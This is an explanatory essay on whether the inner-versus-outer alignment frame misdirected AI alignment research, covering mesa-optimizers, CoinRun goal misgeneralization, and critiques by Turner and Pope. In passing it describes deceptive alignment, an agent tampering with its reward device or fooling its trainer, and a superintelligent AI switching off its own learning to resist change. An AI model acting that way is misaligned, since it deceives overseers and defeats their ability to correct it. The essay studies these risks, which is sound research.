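# Did the Inner versus Outer Alignment Frame Misdirect Alignment Research? How Such a Claim Can Be Tested

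## What is the inner versus outer alignment frame?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend and to prevent "AI systems that pursue unintended goals" (Shah, Varma et al., 2022). Since 2019, many alignment researchers have divided this problem into outer and inner alignment, a division known as the inner-outer frame. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the developers want. Inner alignment is the match between the goal the trained model pursues and the training objective. Some researchers think the frame harmed the field, while others still use it to organize their thinking.

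### How a model comes out of training

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. They also write a training objective, a rule that scores each piece of behaviour. A score that measures error is called a loss, and lower is better. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting in an environment, the score is called a reward, and higher is better. A learning algorithm, generally some form of gradient descent, then repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score on the latest examples. After training ends, the objective no longer directly affects the model, and the parameters determine what it does.

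This procedure can fail in two ways. The developers can write a rule that rewards something they did not want, and the model can find and exploit the flaw, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming. In goal misgeneralization, the rule is correct, but the model scores well during training by pursuing a different goal, which leads it to behave badly in new situations.

### The definitions of 2019

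In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined inner and outer alignment while studying the fairly narrow question of what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A system's behaviour alone does not make it an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. A neural network could be like the bottle cap, or it could have learned to predict the results of several plans and pick the best one.

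Four terms follow from this:

- The base optimizer is the learning algorithm, which searches through possible parameter settings.
- The base objective is the criterion it uses to choose among them, in other words the loss or reward.
- A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of one level up.
- The mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to choose among its own possible outputs. No programmer writes it. Training finds it, because a model with that criterion performed well on the training examples.

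Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the terms with evolution. Natural selection acts roughly as a base optimizer for genetic fitness, and it produced human brains, which themselves plan and search. People do not generally care how common their genes become, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an evocative analogy and warn against relying on it heavily.

Outer alignment means making the base objective match the programmers' intended goal, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. If both hold, the model optimizes for the goal its programmers intended.

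In this version, the inner problem exists only if training produces mesa-optimizers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" allows that developers might be able to prevent them from arising, and says that the machine learning systems of 2019 produced no dangerous ones. The main risk it describes for later systems is deceptive alignment, in which a capable model with the wrong mesa-objective behaves well in training for as long as that serves its own objective.

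### One example, both halves

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing learning agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original design, in which the agent starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by collecting a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels, with 10 points for the coin, and then moved the coin to random places.

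Take the outer half first. Suppose the designers want an agent that collects coins. The reward pays for exactly that and nothing else, so base objective and intention match, and outer alignment holds more or less by construction. (It is rarely this easy. Nobody can write down "gives good advice" the way one can write down "touched the coin".)

Inner alignment fails in this example. The real reward, R, gives 10 points for reaching the coin. An imagined reward, R′, gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so any run that would earn R′ also earns R. The learning algorithm receives rewards only from these levels, and nothing in them favours "get the coin" over "go right". The network therefore tends to learn whichever goal is easier to learn. Here it learned "go right", and when the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored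 it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

The same run past the coin would count as an outer failure if the designers had wanted the agent to collect the coin but had rewarded it for reaching the right-hand end because that was easier. The agent would then get full reward for behaviour they didn't want. Under the actual reward, which is for collecting the coin, it gets nothing. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to tell the two failures apart. A model that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while a model with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly.

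Inferring a goal from behaviour takes care even in a game this simple. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them on its way. Langosco and colleagues tested the "go right" reading by making the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the component of the same system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the component that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the model was not quite pursuing a single goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

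This agent may not meet the 2019 definition of inner misalignment, even though it is used as the textbook case. Under that definition, the agent has an inner alignment problem only if it is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that its network searches over plans using some internal "go right" objective. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization depends only on behaviour. It requires that reward in the new environment is low and that the agent's movements are more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is an unoptimized device.

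### How the definitions moved

Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, has since restated his definitions of the terms several times, and how the coin-chasing agent is classified depends on which version is used.

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a 2020 post Hubinger wrote to clear up confusion, defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is trying to do what humans want. The post reserves "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and uses "objective robustness" for the wider problem of a model whose apparent goal drifts from the training objective, whatever goes on inside it. The CoinRun agent fails at objective robustness, but whether it also fails at inner alignment remains open.

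A year later he rebuilt both definitions around what he called training stories. Alex Turner, who became one of the frame's main critics, quotes the new definitions in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. A training goal is a mechanistic description of the model that developers hope to get. A training rationale explains why training will produce that model rather than another. Outer alignment now means choosing a loss or reward that developers would be glad to see a model optimize. Inner alignment now means finding a training rationale that really does lead to a model of that kind.

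In 2019, a model with its own internal optimization was a hazard that developers might hope to avoid, but in the 2021 wording, developers are trying to build a model that optimizes for its reward. The CoinRun agent's failure now counts as an inner alignment failure whether or not the agent performs search. The training goal was an agent that seeks coins, and the rationale (reward coins, in levels where coins are always on the right) gave no reason to expect one. Scattering a few of the coins provides a better rationale.

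The wording had changed again by November 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Hubinger describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. Neither description mentions a loss function or a mesa-optimizer.

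This kind of drift is understandable. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the 2019 paper was meant to "create a lot of terminology" and that terms evolve. But anyone who praises or blames "the frame" has to specify which version they mean. An argument that mesa-optimizers are unlikely considerably weakens the 2019 version of inner alignment but barely affects the 2025 one.

### Three jobs for one distinction

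Researchers have also used the distinction to sort failures, to structure a plan for building aligned AI, and to describe an optimizer found inside another optimizer. These uses matter more than the distinction's wording for judging whether the frame misdirected research.

One use of the frame is to classify failures. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo considers a policy (the trained agent's rule for acting) that earns high reward in training and is then placed in a new environment with no further training. If it behaves incompetently, the failure is one of capability. If it behaves competently but in ways people don't want, the failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give it a low one. This test works well for CoinRun, where anyone can compute the reward for a moved coin. Ngo points out that it works less well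 when the new environment is very different, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it, and the diagnosis depends on which one the analyst picks. He therefore also offers a version based on whether the misbehaviour came mainly from wrong rewards in training or mainly from the way the network tends to generalize. He calls this a rough classification, since both contribute to everything the policy does.

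Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses "outer" and "inner" alignment mostly to describe a plan. In a December interview on AXRP (2021), he described "a two step plan" in which developers first develop an objective that captures what humans want well enough, then build a system that has internalized that objective, or at least does no other optimizing. He did not think one could point to the outer part and the inner part of a system. Several possible routes to safe AI divide into these two steps, he said, but not all, and even on those that do, he expected the finished solution to have no separate component for each step. He valued the outer half as a warm-up problem. If the reward is good and no single decision can do much damage, developers can keep retraining the system as it acts and correct its mistakes as they appear. A researcher can therefore set fast catastrophes aside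 for a while and work on the reward.

Researchers who treat the split as the outline of a plan can also check other people's plans against it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed each proposal separately on outer alignment and inner alignment, along with two measures of competitiveness, and remarked that earlier literature had mostly focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner. This counts in the frame's favour, because such a gap is hard to notice before someone has distinguished the two problems.

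The third use, which is the original one, describes an optimizer found inside another optimizer. This use involves a claim about what networks contain. Hubinger argued in the AXRP interview that we should expect training to produce internal search, because search is relatively simple and generalizes well. Interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally, could in principle show whether he is right.

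A criticism of one of these uses may not apply to the others. If analysts cannot agree on how to sort a failure, that counts against the sorting scheme but doesn't affect Christiano's plan. If the plan includes a task that researchers never needed to perform, networks may still contain mesa-optimizers. And if networks turn out to contain none, Ngo's sorting by reward still works, because it doesn't depend on what is inside the network.

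### Why a framework is harder to refute than a hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues aptly called their work a framework. A conceptual framework is a shared set of concepts that researchers use to identify problems and decide what would count as solving them. It consists largely of definitions and distinctions. Definitions cannot be false, unlike a hypothesis, which an experiment can test, such as "an agent trained with the coin always on the right will ignore a coin placed elsewhere".

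In *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology*, first published in 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1983) distinguished questions asked inside a framework from the question of whether to adopt it, a distinction that applies fairly well here. Once people have adopted a framework, they can answer questions inside it by logic or observation, such as whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred. Whether to adopt the framework is a practical decision that depends on how efficient, fruitful and simple it is for the purpose at hand, all of which are matters of degree. Researchers working inside the inner-outer frame can ask whether a particular network is a mesa-optimizer. Whether alignment researchers should divide their problem this way is a question about the frame itself, and no single experiment can answer it with a yes or a no.

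Carnap was writing about languages for talking of numbers and properties, but a framework in a working science also gives researchers problems to work on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that one function of a paradigm is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve. The inner-outer frame is much smaller than a Kuhnian paradigm, but it also supplies puzzles. Researchers can describe the CoinRun agent in two ways that both fit every observation in the experiment. A researcher who has learned the frame sees a wrong goal, which raises the question of what goals networks form and how to detect them. A researcher from mainstream machine learning can see a spurious correlation in the training data, which suggests work on more varied data.

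For the same reason, evidence against a framework is seldom obvious. In Turner's example, researchers have tried for years without success to write an objective that stays safe when a very capable system optimizes for it, even for tasks as modest as making diamonds or copying a strawberry. These failures could be explained equally by alignment being hard or by the search for such an objective being the wrong approach. Turner favours the second explanation.

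A framework can also mislead while everything its users assert is true. The arrows in Hubinger's 2020 diagram run one way: if a model is both outer and inner aligned, then it is trying to do what people want. Hubinger noted that the reverse need not hold. A reader who takes in the diagram and forgets the note will come away with two problems that look compulsory, and may spend years on them when some other route avoids both. Nobody has told that reader anything false. (The 2019 paper did go further in one place. It stated that if developers cannot reliably prevent mesa-optimizers, some solution to both problems "will be necessary" to align them. That is an ordinary claim, and a critic can dispute it as one.)

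Hubinger and colleagues had themselves made a complaint of this kind about earlier writing that called learned optimizers "optimization daemons". In a footnote to the 2019 paper, they called that framework potentially misleading and said they hoped to supplant it. They objected that the term had grown out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations.

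## What do critics say the frame did to alignment research?

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, sister discussion sites where many alignment researchers publish, review older posts every year. In the review of 2019 posts, one reader, apparently Rohin Shah, nominated the forum version of *Risks from Learned Optimization* and listed the harm he thought it had done. His complaint about Hubinger and colleagues' framework was much like the one they had made about the "optimization daemons" framework about eighteen months earlier.

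Alex Turner made a longer and more confident attack in 2022, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, and widened it in 2024. The 2022 essay includes a long passage by his fellow researcher Quintin Pope. These critics are not independent of one another, since Turner writes that the essay would not exist without Pope's ideas and thanks Shah, among others, for feedback.

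### A nomination with complaints attached

The reviewer objected to how the paper limited inner alignment to mesa-optimizers, and to the view of AI behind that choice. In this view, a trained network looks like a mess but has something like a program at its core, so it makes sense to expect a search algorithm there. He doubted that this is true of neural networks or human brains. He also said that the paper had left other researchers confused about what counts as mesa-optimization, that they answered any advance with "but what about mesa optimization" even when the advance was useful for other reasons, and that the paper tended to make people "take worse steps in choosing future research topics".

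If the reviewer was Shah, he had once found the idea quite plausible. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he guessed that if artificial general intelligence arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques, there was about a 70% chance it would be a mesa-optimizer. He reasoned that gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so training could only achieve sophisticated learning by producing a model that does the learning itself. This notion of a mesa-optimizer is looser than the 2019 definition, so his guess is compatible with the later criticism.

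Hubinger asked which worse topics the reviewer had in mind, and the reviewer gave a fairly short list. The reviewer knew of at least one proposal to construct an example of a learned search algorithm. He also assessed five experiments that Hubinger had suggested. He liked one, and expected to learn nothing of interest from two others because results from small environments would not carry over to large ones. He thought the remaining two were interesting AI research that would not improve our understanding of inner alignment.

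Hubinger thought the paper should make people more interested in transparency (another name for interpretability) and robustness, and less interested in carefully designing incentives and training environments. The reviewer agreed, and found it plausible that the paper had increased interest in transparency. So the two were closer on the choice of topics than the original complaint suggests, though they disagreed about some of the areas where research effort had gone.

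The complaint about dismissing other work mostly concerned reward learning, in which a system learns from human behaviour or feedback what it should be rewarded for. The reviewer often sensed an unspoken view that there was little point in this work, because mesa-optimization would still be a worry even if it succeeded. But he had no concrete example, and he acknowledged that perhaps nobody held this view and he might be imagining it. He also warned that he was writing as a "critical reviewer" and with hindsight.

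Others in the same thread were more positive. Adam Shimi, who was collaborating with Hubinger at the time, called the paper a classic and said that earlier alignment writing had focused on finding the right objective. He counted 62 later Alignment Forum posts that linked to it, against 8 citations on Google Scholar. Another reviewer knew of only two earlier public treatments of the worry, one limited to a special theoretical setting and the other short and hard to find. Both reviewers doubted that "search" was the right way to define an optimizer. Shimi's count shows that the paper had influence, which is necessary for any claim that it did harm, but doesn't show whether that influence was good or bad.

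The critical reviewer nominated the paper anyway. Relatively little had been said publicly about the problem before it, and he thought people often have to say confused things about a topic before they understand it.

### An agent that wants high marks

Turner criticizes a strategy with three steps. First, developers write an objective that captures what they want so well that even a very capable system can safely optimize it, which he calls robust grading. Second, they train the AI on that objective, and third, they get the AI to care about nothing else. He argues that each step adds either a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption, and he sees many or all of them in most alignment plans.

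His argument against robust grading starts with why a sensible person might want it. Suppose the developers want an AI that makes diamonds. The AI must somehow grade possible plans to choose one, so it seems to need a grading procedure whose top-rated plan really does produce diamonds. The developers would naturally write that procedure, train the AI with it, and make sure the AI uses it when choosing.

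Turner thinks this goes wrong when the AI starts to aim for high grades. If training succeeds, the AI wants its plans to score well, and it cares about making diamonds only if that is the only way to get the score. By contrast, someone planning an evening out picks the plan she feels best about, but she wants a good evening, and her feeling about the plan is a by-product.

This matters more as the AI becomes more capable. Any grader will overrate some plans, and an AI that wants high grades has a strong reason to look for them, while one that wants diamonds does not. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any objective of this kind, because the number of possible plans is enormous, the AI searching them is superintelligent, and real tasks have unclear boundaries. The developers then have to make the grader withstand attacks from the AI they built.

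He offers something close to a proof that the most literal version of outer alignment is impossible. Any score has to come from a physical device, and an agent with enough freedom of action can raise the score by altering the device. Penalties for tampering don't help much if the agent is maximizing its average score over a long time. If tampering takes ten steps and each step scores minus 1,000, the average over a million steps falls by only about 0.01, and after that the agent can set the score as high as the device allows.

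Paul Christiano, whose two-step plan is Turner's main example, asked for less than a perfect objective. Commenting on a draft, he said that the reward need not capture exactly how good an action is, but must track it well enough, in the situations the system can reach, that the system can't predict where the two differ. This standard is still demanding. Turner also imagines a defender who points out that some objectives are harder to game than others. He answers that small differences in this respect stop mattering under strong enough optimization, which is the condition people using the frame are supposed to plan for.

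A commenter on the essay objected that Turner's own approach also seems to need a fairly robust reward, because training keeps producing situations that nobody planned for. The AI might hide a diamond from the evaluator, or someone might show it cubic zirconia by accident. If the reward is wrong in those cases, the AI's values drift. Turner replied that only the rewards given during training affect the network, so a flaw that never comes up during training does no harm. He is right about such flaws, but the commenter's examples were mistakes that would come up during training. For those, the disagreement is about how robust the reward needs to be.

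### The chisel and the statue

Turner's second argument is about what a training signal physically does. One of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE, shows it in a single line. After the agent takes action a in situation s and receives reward r, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to that action, and the gradient (∇) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The learning rate α is a small constant, and the baseline b is roughly the expected reward. The formula uses the reward r only as a multiplier and does not give the network a goal of getting reward. A reward above the baseline makes the network more likely to act that way in similar situations, and a reward below it makes the network less likely to do so.

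Turner therefore argues for a view called "loss as chisel", in which a loss or reward carves patterns of thought into a network and doesn't have to resemble the final goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. An animal trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws in themselves, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand. A developer who insists that the reward must express the final goal gives up this sort of shaping.

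The two views can give opposite advice. Suppose developers put an AI in situations where it would leave the lab without permission, and penalize it for leaving. An AI that cares about people might leave because it wrongly believes someone is dying outside. The penalty then appears to fix a bad behaviour, but it weakens the AI's concern for people and so makes a good AI slightly worse. Turner describes this worry as mostly theoretical. He also concludes that the reward may hardly matter late in training, because a superintelligent AI that didn't want further changes could switch off its own learning. If so, the effort should go into the early and middle stages, when people can also supervise the system more easily.

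Turner still accepts the ordinary way of talking in some cases. He reports that Shah likes to compare "training optimizes the network for reward" to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel view, which is more faithful but harder to use, to quantum mechanics. For chess, Turner is happy to use the simpler view, rewarding wins and letting training sort out the rest. But he thinks many researchers have forgotten that it is an approximation.

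The idea was not entirely new to the field, either. Turner quotes an earlier passage by Richard Ngo, who wrote that an objective function is powerful because samples from it shape an agent's motivations, not because it defines them. The passage supports Turner's scientific argument but somewhat weakens the claim that the frame kept people from seeing the idea.

Some readers accepted Turner's chisel view of loss but drew the opposite conclusion from it. One agreed that robust grading is extremely hard and that losses don't directly set a model's goals, but thought this left developers with even less control over the resulting model, and so made alignment harder. Turner raises a related objection through an imagined opponent, who says that trying to "just understand training" has its own long record of failure. Turner concedes that a precise theory probably won't arrive in time, but argues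 that anyone pursuing inner alignment has the same problem, since they too must get a particular structure into a network. He gave himself about a year to produce confirmed insights from the chisel view.

### Where human values came from

The third argument appeals to humans, the only existing minds with human values. Human brains have reward circuitry, and on the frame's logic a well-made person would pursue reward, or the things that trigger it, but people mostly don't. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximizing anything in his reward system. Past rewards helped to form his loyalty to his friends, and that loyalty now motivates him independently of reward. In the frame's terms, his values are an inner alignment failure. This argument uses the brain's reward signal in place of genetic fitness, which the 2019 paper used in its comparison with evolution.

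The circuitry would also fail the outer test. Turner cites a medical case from 1986 in which a woman who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain found that she could use it to produce intense pleasure. She spent whole days pressing the button and neglected her family and her health. People generally don't optimize their reward, and her case suggests that the results would be bad if they did.

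Turner also asks why an AI should have only one goal, when people care about many things at once. He thinks an AI that cared about both people and paperclips would protect people and make paperclips, so developers might get a tolerable result without getting all of its values right. He admits that this assumes the values work the way he describes.

An obvious objection is that AI need not get its values the way people do, just as aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Turner replies that if inner alignment were a good way to produce human-compatible values, we should have been somewhat more likely to find that people got theirs that way. He argues that they didn't, so we should shift somewhat towards the other hypothesis. He guesses that the shift is "around a bit or so", which would take someone from even odds to about two to one against the frame. That is much more modest than the essay's title.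 The evidence is also somewhat circular, because "human-compatible" values are more or less the values humans have, so whatever process made humans was bound to be the one that produced them.

### How much of the frame these arguments reach

Turner's three arguments apply to the frame as a plan for building aligned AI. They mostly don't apply to Ngo's classification of failures, and they don't establish whether networks contain mesa-optimizers. One commenter had always treated the distinction as a useful way to find flaws in a proposal, and was surprised that anyone saw inner and outer alignment as separate problems to solve.

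Turner says he is not criticizing every version of the frame. Hubinger had privately given him a looser definition, in which developers want a model with the goal that the reward describes. Turner applied it to a hypothetical AI that runs through mazes to reach gold coins while a trainer watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button. A clever AI could fool the trainer by putting a fake picture behind the glass. Under the looser definition, this need not matter if training produces an AI that really wants gold coins. Hubinger accepted this as a reasonable account of his view, though according to Turner's write-up, Hubinger still expects that developers would have to worry about such tricks in practice. Turner disagreed with this version much less.

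Hubinger had also publicly conceded part of the point before Turner's essay. He said "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" was that it presumes one right way to build an aligned model, which is to find an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimizes it. He came to this view through his own work on training stories, so at least one of the frame's inventors found the restriction while still working with the frame.

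### Pope and the Fermi paradox

Quintin Pope makes the most sweeping charge. He argues that if human values come from an inner alignment failure, the default approach should be to study which values such failures produce and to arrange a failure that produces values like ours. He writes that researchers' actual approach was to "almost completely wall off that entire search space".

His analogy is with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. The Drake equation makes their absence seem surprising. It estimates the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as the number of suitable planets and the chance that life arises on one of them. With a single best guess for each factor, the result can easily be many civilizations, so people proposed that aliens hide or destroy themselves. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* instead kept the full uncertainty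 about each factor. Some factors could be many powers of ten smaller than the best guess, so an empty galaxy is quite likely even when the average estimate is high. Pope thinks this removes the puzzle, which further theories about alien behaviour could not have done.

He calls these "few-cruxed problems", meaning that a handful of wrong background assumptions block nearly all progress. The effort people spent before finding those assumptions is almost no guide to how much work remains afterwards. The two he names for alignment are that human value formation is complex and that researchers should be trying to avoid inner alignment failures.

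The analogy explains well how a whole community could work hard and get nowhere, but it is not evidence that this happened in alignment. Pope claims that if the true solution looks like a carefully arranged inner alignment failure, then the field could not have found it. Whether the solution looks like that is what's in dispute. His rule about effort also makes the charge hard to test by the field's record, because years of failure fit a blocked field and a hard problem equally well. He accepts that the new approach might turn out to be impossible after much exploration, and says that people would then have good reason to look elsewhere.

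### The tens of thousands of hours

In 2024 Turner roughly estimated that early errors in the field had cost tens of thousands of researcher-hours, or about five to fifty person-years at 2,000 hours per working year. Turner was writing about a different mistake, so the estimate doesn't measure any time lost to the inner-outer frame.

The mistake Turner meant was the belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek to maximize their reward. His example was Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which predates the 2019 paper. Bostrom had argued that such systems tend to seize control of their own reward signal as they become more intelligent, and that reinforcement learning therefore looked unpromising. Turner called this nonsense, for the reasons behind the chisel view, and noted that developers now rely on reinforcement learning to make language models behave. He counted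 himself among those the mistake had misled, having spent thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking. He did not explain how he arrived at the total.

The two errors are related, but the frame's connection to this one depends on which version of the frame is meant. The 2019 paper warned that a trained model may not pursue its reward, which runs against the belief that Turner blames. His complaint better fits the later definition, on which developers aim for a model that does optimize its reward. Under either version, research hours attributed to that belief can't simply be attributed to the frame.

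Turner also complained that year that words like "reward" and "optimizer" suggest conclusions nobody has argued for. He wrote that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to subtle word games.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed that many of the terms are suggestive and that this is bad, but he denied that it does much damage to the better arguments for risk. He suggested that if such an argument uses the word "reward", replacing it with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" leaves the argument just as strong. He thought many arguments in the field were poor, but because of sloppy reasoning in general, not wordplay. Turner still thought that a substantial part of the problem does depend on the words.

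Another commenter agreed that only a handful of people understand the arguments well enough to avoid these traps, but denied that the field had failed. On this view, a field's success depends much more on its best performance than on its average, so a long list of confused people proves little. This is a fair reply to the complaint that many researchers are confused, but a weaker one to Pope, because a wrong assumption shared by everyone would hold back the best researchers too. It also depends on the best work setting the field's direction, when average researchers still choose their own projects and advise newcomers.

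Another commenter, who was at a Berkeley alignment research centre from 2017 to 2021, doubted that any of the doctoral students there had missed the idea of reward as a weight on updates. Turner replied that people can derive the equation and still reason as if the model wanted reward. If he is right, asking researchers whether they know the mathematics won't reveal the confusion, and one would have to watch how they use it.

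### Five kinds of charge and the traces they would leave

Between them, the critics say the frame confused people, diverted their effort, blocked alternatives, distorted beliefs about how hard alignment is, and encouraged unfair dismissal of other work. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for each should appear in different places.

Confusion caused by the frame should be visible in researchers' conclusions. Researchers who merely use "inner alignment" in different senses will stop disagreeing about a case once somebody asks for definitions. Harmful confusion would remain even then. For example, someone would infer that an AI trained on a reward must want the reward, and would give up the inference only when made to restate it without the usual terms. Experienced researchers should also show this confusion. Turner reports that he still found much of the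 debate over the terms confusing as a relatively senior researcher.

If the frame diverted effort, there should be projects that made sense only to people who accepted it and whose results few others could use. There should also be researchers who can name the better work they would have done instead. The reviewer's proposal to construct a learned search algorithm may be one such project. Hubinger's reply implies that work on transparency and robustness grew after 2019 and that the people doing it gave the paper as a reason. The frame may have both diverted effort and encouraged this work.

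Blocked alternatives are the hardest to observe, because an outsider can't easily distinguish an idea that people suppressed from one that nobody had thought of yet. The telling sign would be a proposal that researchers dropped because it failed the outer or inner test, without asking what training on it would produce. Turner's deliberately simple example is to reward the AI whenever it makes you smile. This is obviously hopeless as an outer objective, but on the chisel view nobody yet knows what values it would instil. Pope's version of the charge also predicts that progress should come quickly once people let go of the two assumptions.

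If the frame has distorted researchers' sense of how difficult alignment is, they would cite the failure to write a safe objective as a main reason for pessimism, and would change their estimates if they decided that no such objective is necessary. Finding that users of the frame are more pessimistic than other researchers wouldn't be enough, because pessimistic researchers may prefer the frame. Turner warns that the frame can also encourage optimism, such as the hope that the simplest thing for a model to do is adopt the objective it was trained on.

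Unfair dismissal should be the easiest charge to document. The evidence would be reviews, forum replies and funding decisions that reject work on reward learning because it doesn't solve the problem of mesa-optimizers, even though it never claimed to. The objection is fair when someone presents a complete plan for safe AI. Much of the field's debate is public and written, so if a thorough search found few unfair dismissals, that would count against this charge far more than a similar lack of evidence would count against the claim about blocked alternatives.

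## How can a conceptual framework lead researchers astray?

The critics claim that the inner-outer frame harmed alignment research even though the field was full of able people who wanted to solve the problem. Two bodies of work make such harm more plausible. Psychologists have shown in experiments that knowing a familiar method can keep people from finding a better one, even when they are looking for it. Philosophers of science have built models in which a community settles on the wrong approach even though every member reasons sensibly. But the experiments last only minutes and the models leave out most of what scientists do, so neither can show that a particular framework did damage.

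### A practised method hides a simpler one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water with imaginary, unmarked jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one of his problems, in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The volunteers solved several more problems with the same steps. Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. Many used the same steps again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20) and didn't notice that 23 − 3 is also 20.

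So far the habit had slowed them only a little. Luchins then gave them a problem that looked the same but that only the short method could solve, such as getting 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. (The long method gives 42.) Many volunteers said it was impossible. A control group who had seen none of the earlier problems solved it quickly.

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this on 81 students and found that it did:

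| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed either | Solved the problem that only the short method solves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem was enough to make most students miss the shortcut, but few got completely stuck until they had done twenty or more. A problem that the long method couldn't solve helped students notice the short one. Before that problem, 24 of the 81 students used the short method on both of the problems that allowed a choice, and after it 44 did so on the next two.

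### Strong chess players do it too

Jar puzzles are simple, and the volunteers had no expertise in them. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, looked for the same effect in expert chess players and recorded their eye movements. The players had to find the quickest checkmate in a position with two possible mates, a five-move "smothered mate" that all good players know and a less familiar mate in three.

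The players soon saw the smothered mate, said they were looking for something shorter, and failed to find it. While they searched, they kept looking back at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter mate, which took three moves. When the experimenters told them afterwards that the shorter mate had been there all along, one player answered, "No, it is impossible," as Bilalić and McLeod recount. A second group saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of them found the mate in three.

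In a related experiment that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, half of the International Masters, 82% of the Masters and all of the Candidate Masters, the weakest of the three groups, missed the shorter mate. All of these players found it once the smothered mate no longer worked. The familiar solution had reduced them to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game. It also kept distracting players after it had stopped working. Those who had seen the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while a comparable group who had not seen the original took 37 seconds.

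Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, confirmed the eye-movement result, but found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere. So fixation is most dangerous when the familiar idea works fairly well.

It is hard to say how far the chess result applies to research frameworks. The chess players were distracted by a complete solution, which no alignment researcher has. On the other hand, a framework rarely fails as plainly as a chess blunder. Bilalić and colleagues also cite studies of insight puzzles in which people kept trying a method that had failed them repeatedly. They suggest that the same mechanism may lead scientists to ignore results that don't fit a favourite theory, but they leave testing this to future work. Scientists also have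 years to think and colleagues who can point out what they have missed, so fixation holds back a field only if nearly everyone shares it or if the people who escape it can't get others to follow.

### Everyone picks the better method

A community can also go wrong without any fixation. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees, correctly, that a chemist who uses X-rays has the better chance. Each therefore sensibly chooses X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

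The trouble is that the twentieth chemist on a method adds much less than the first. In one version of Kitcher's model, n people working on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that the method would work given unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N chemists in all, that sum is largest when the number on the first method is

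n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

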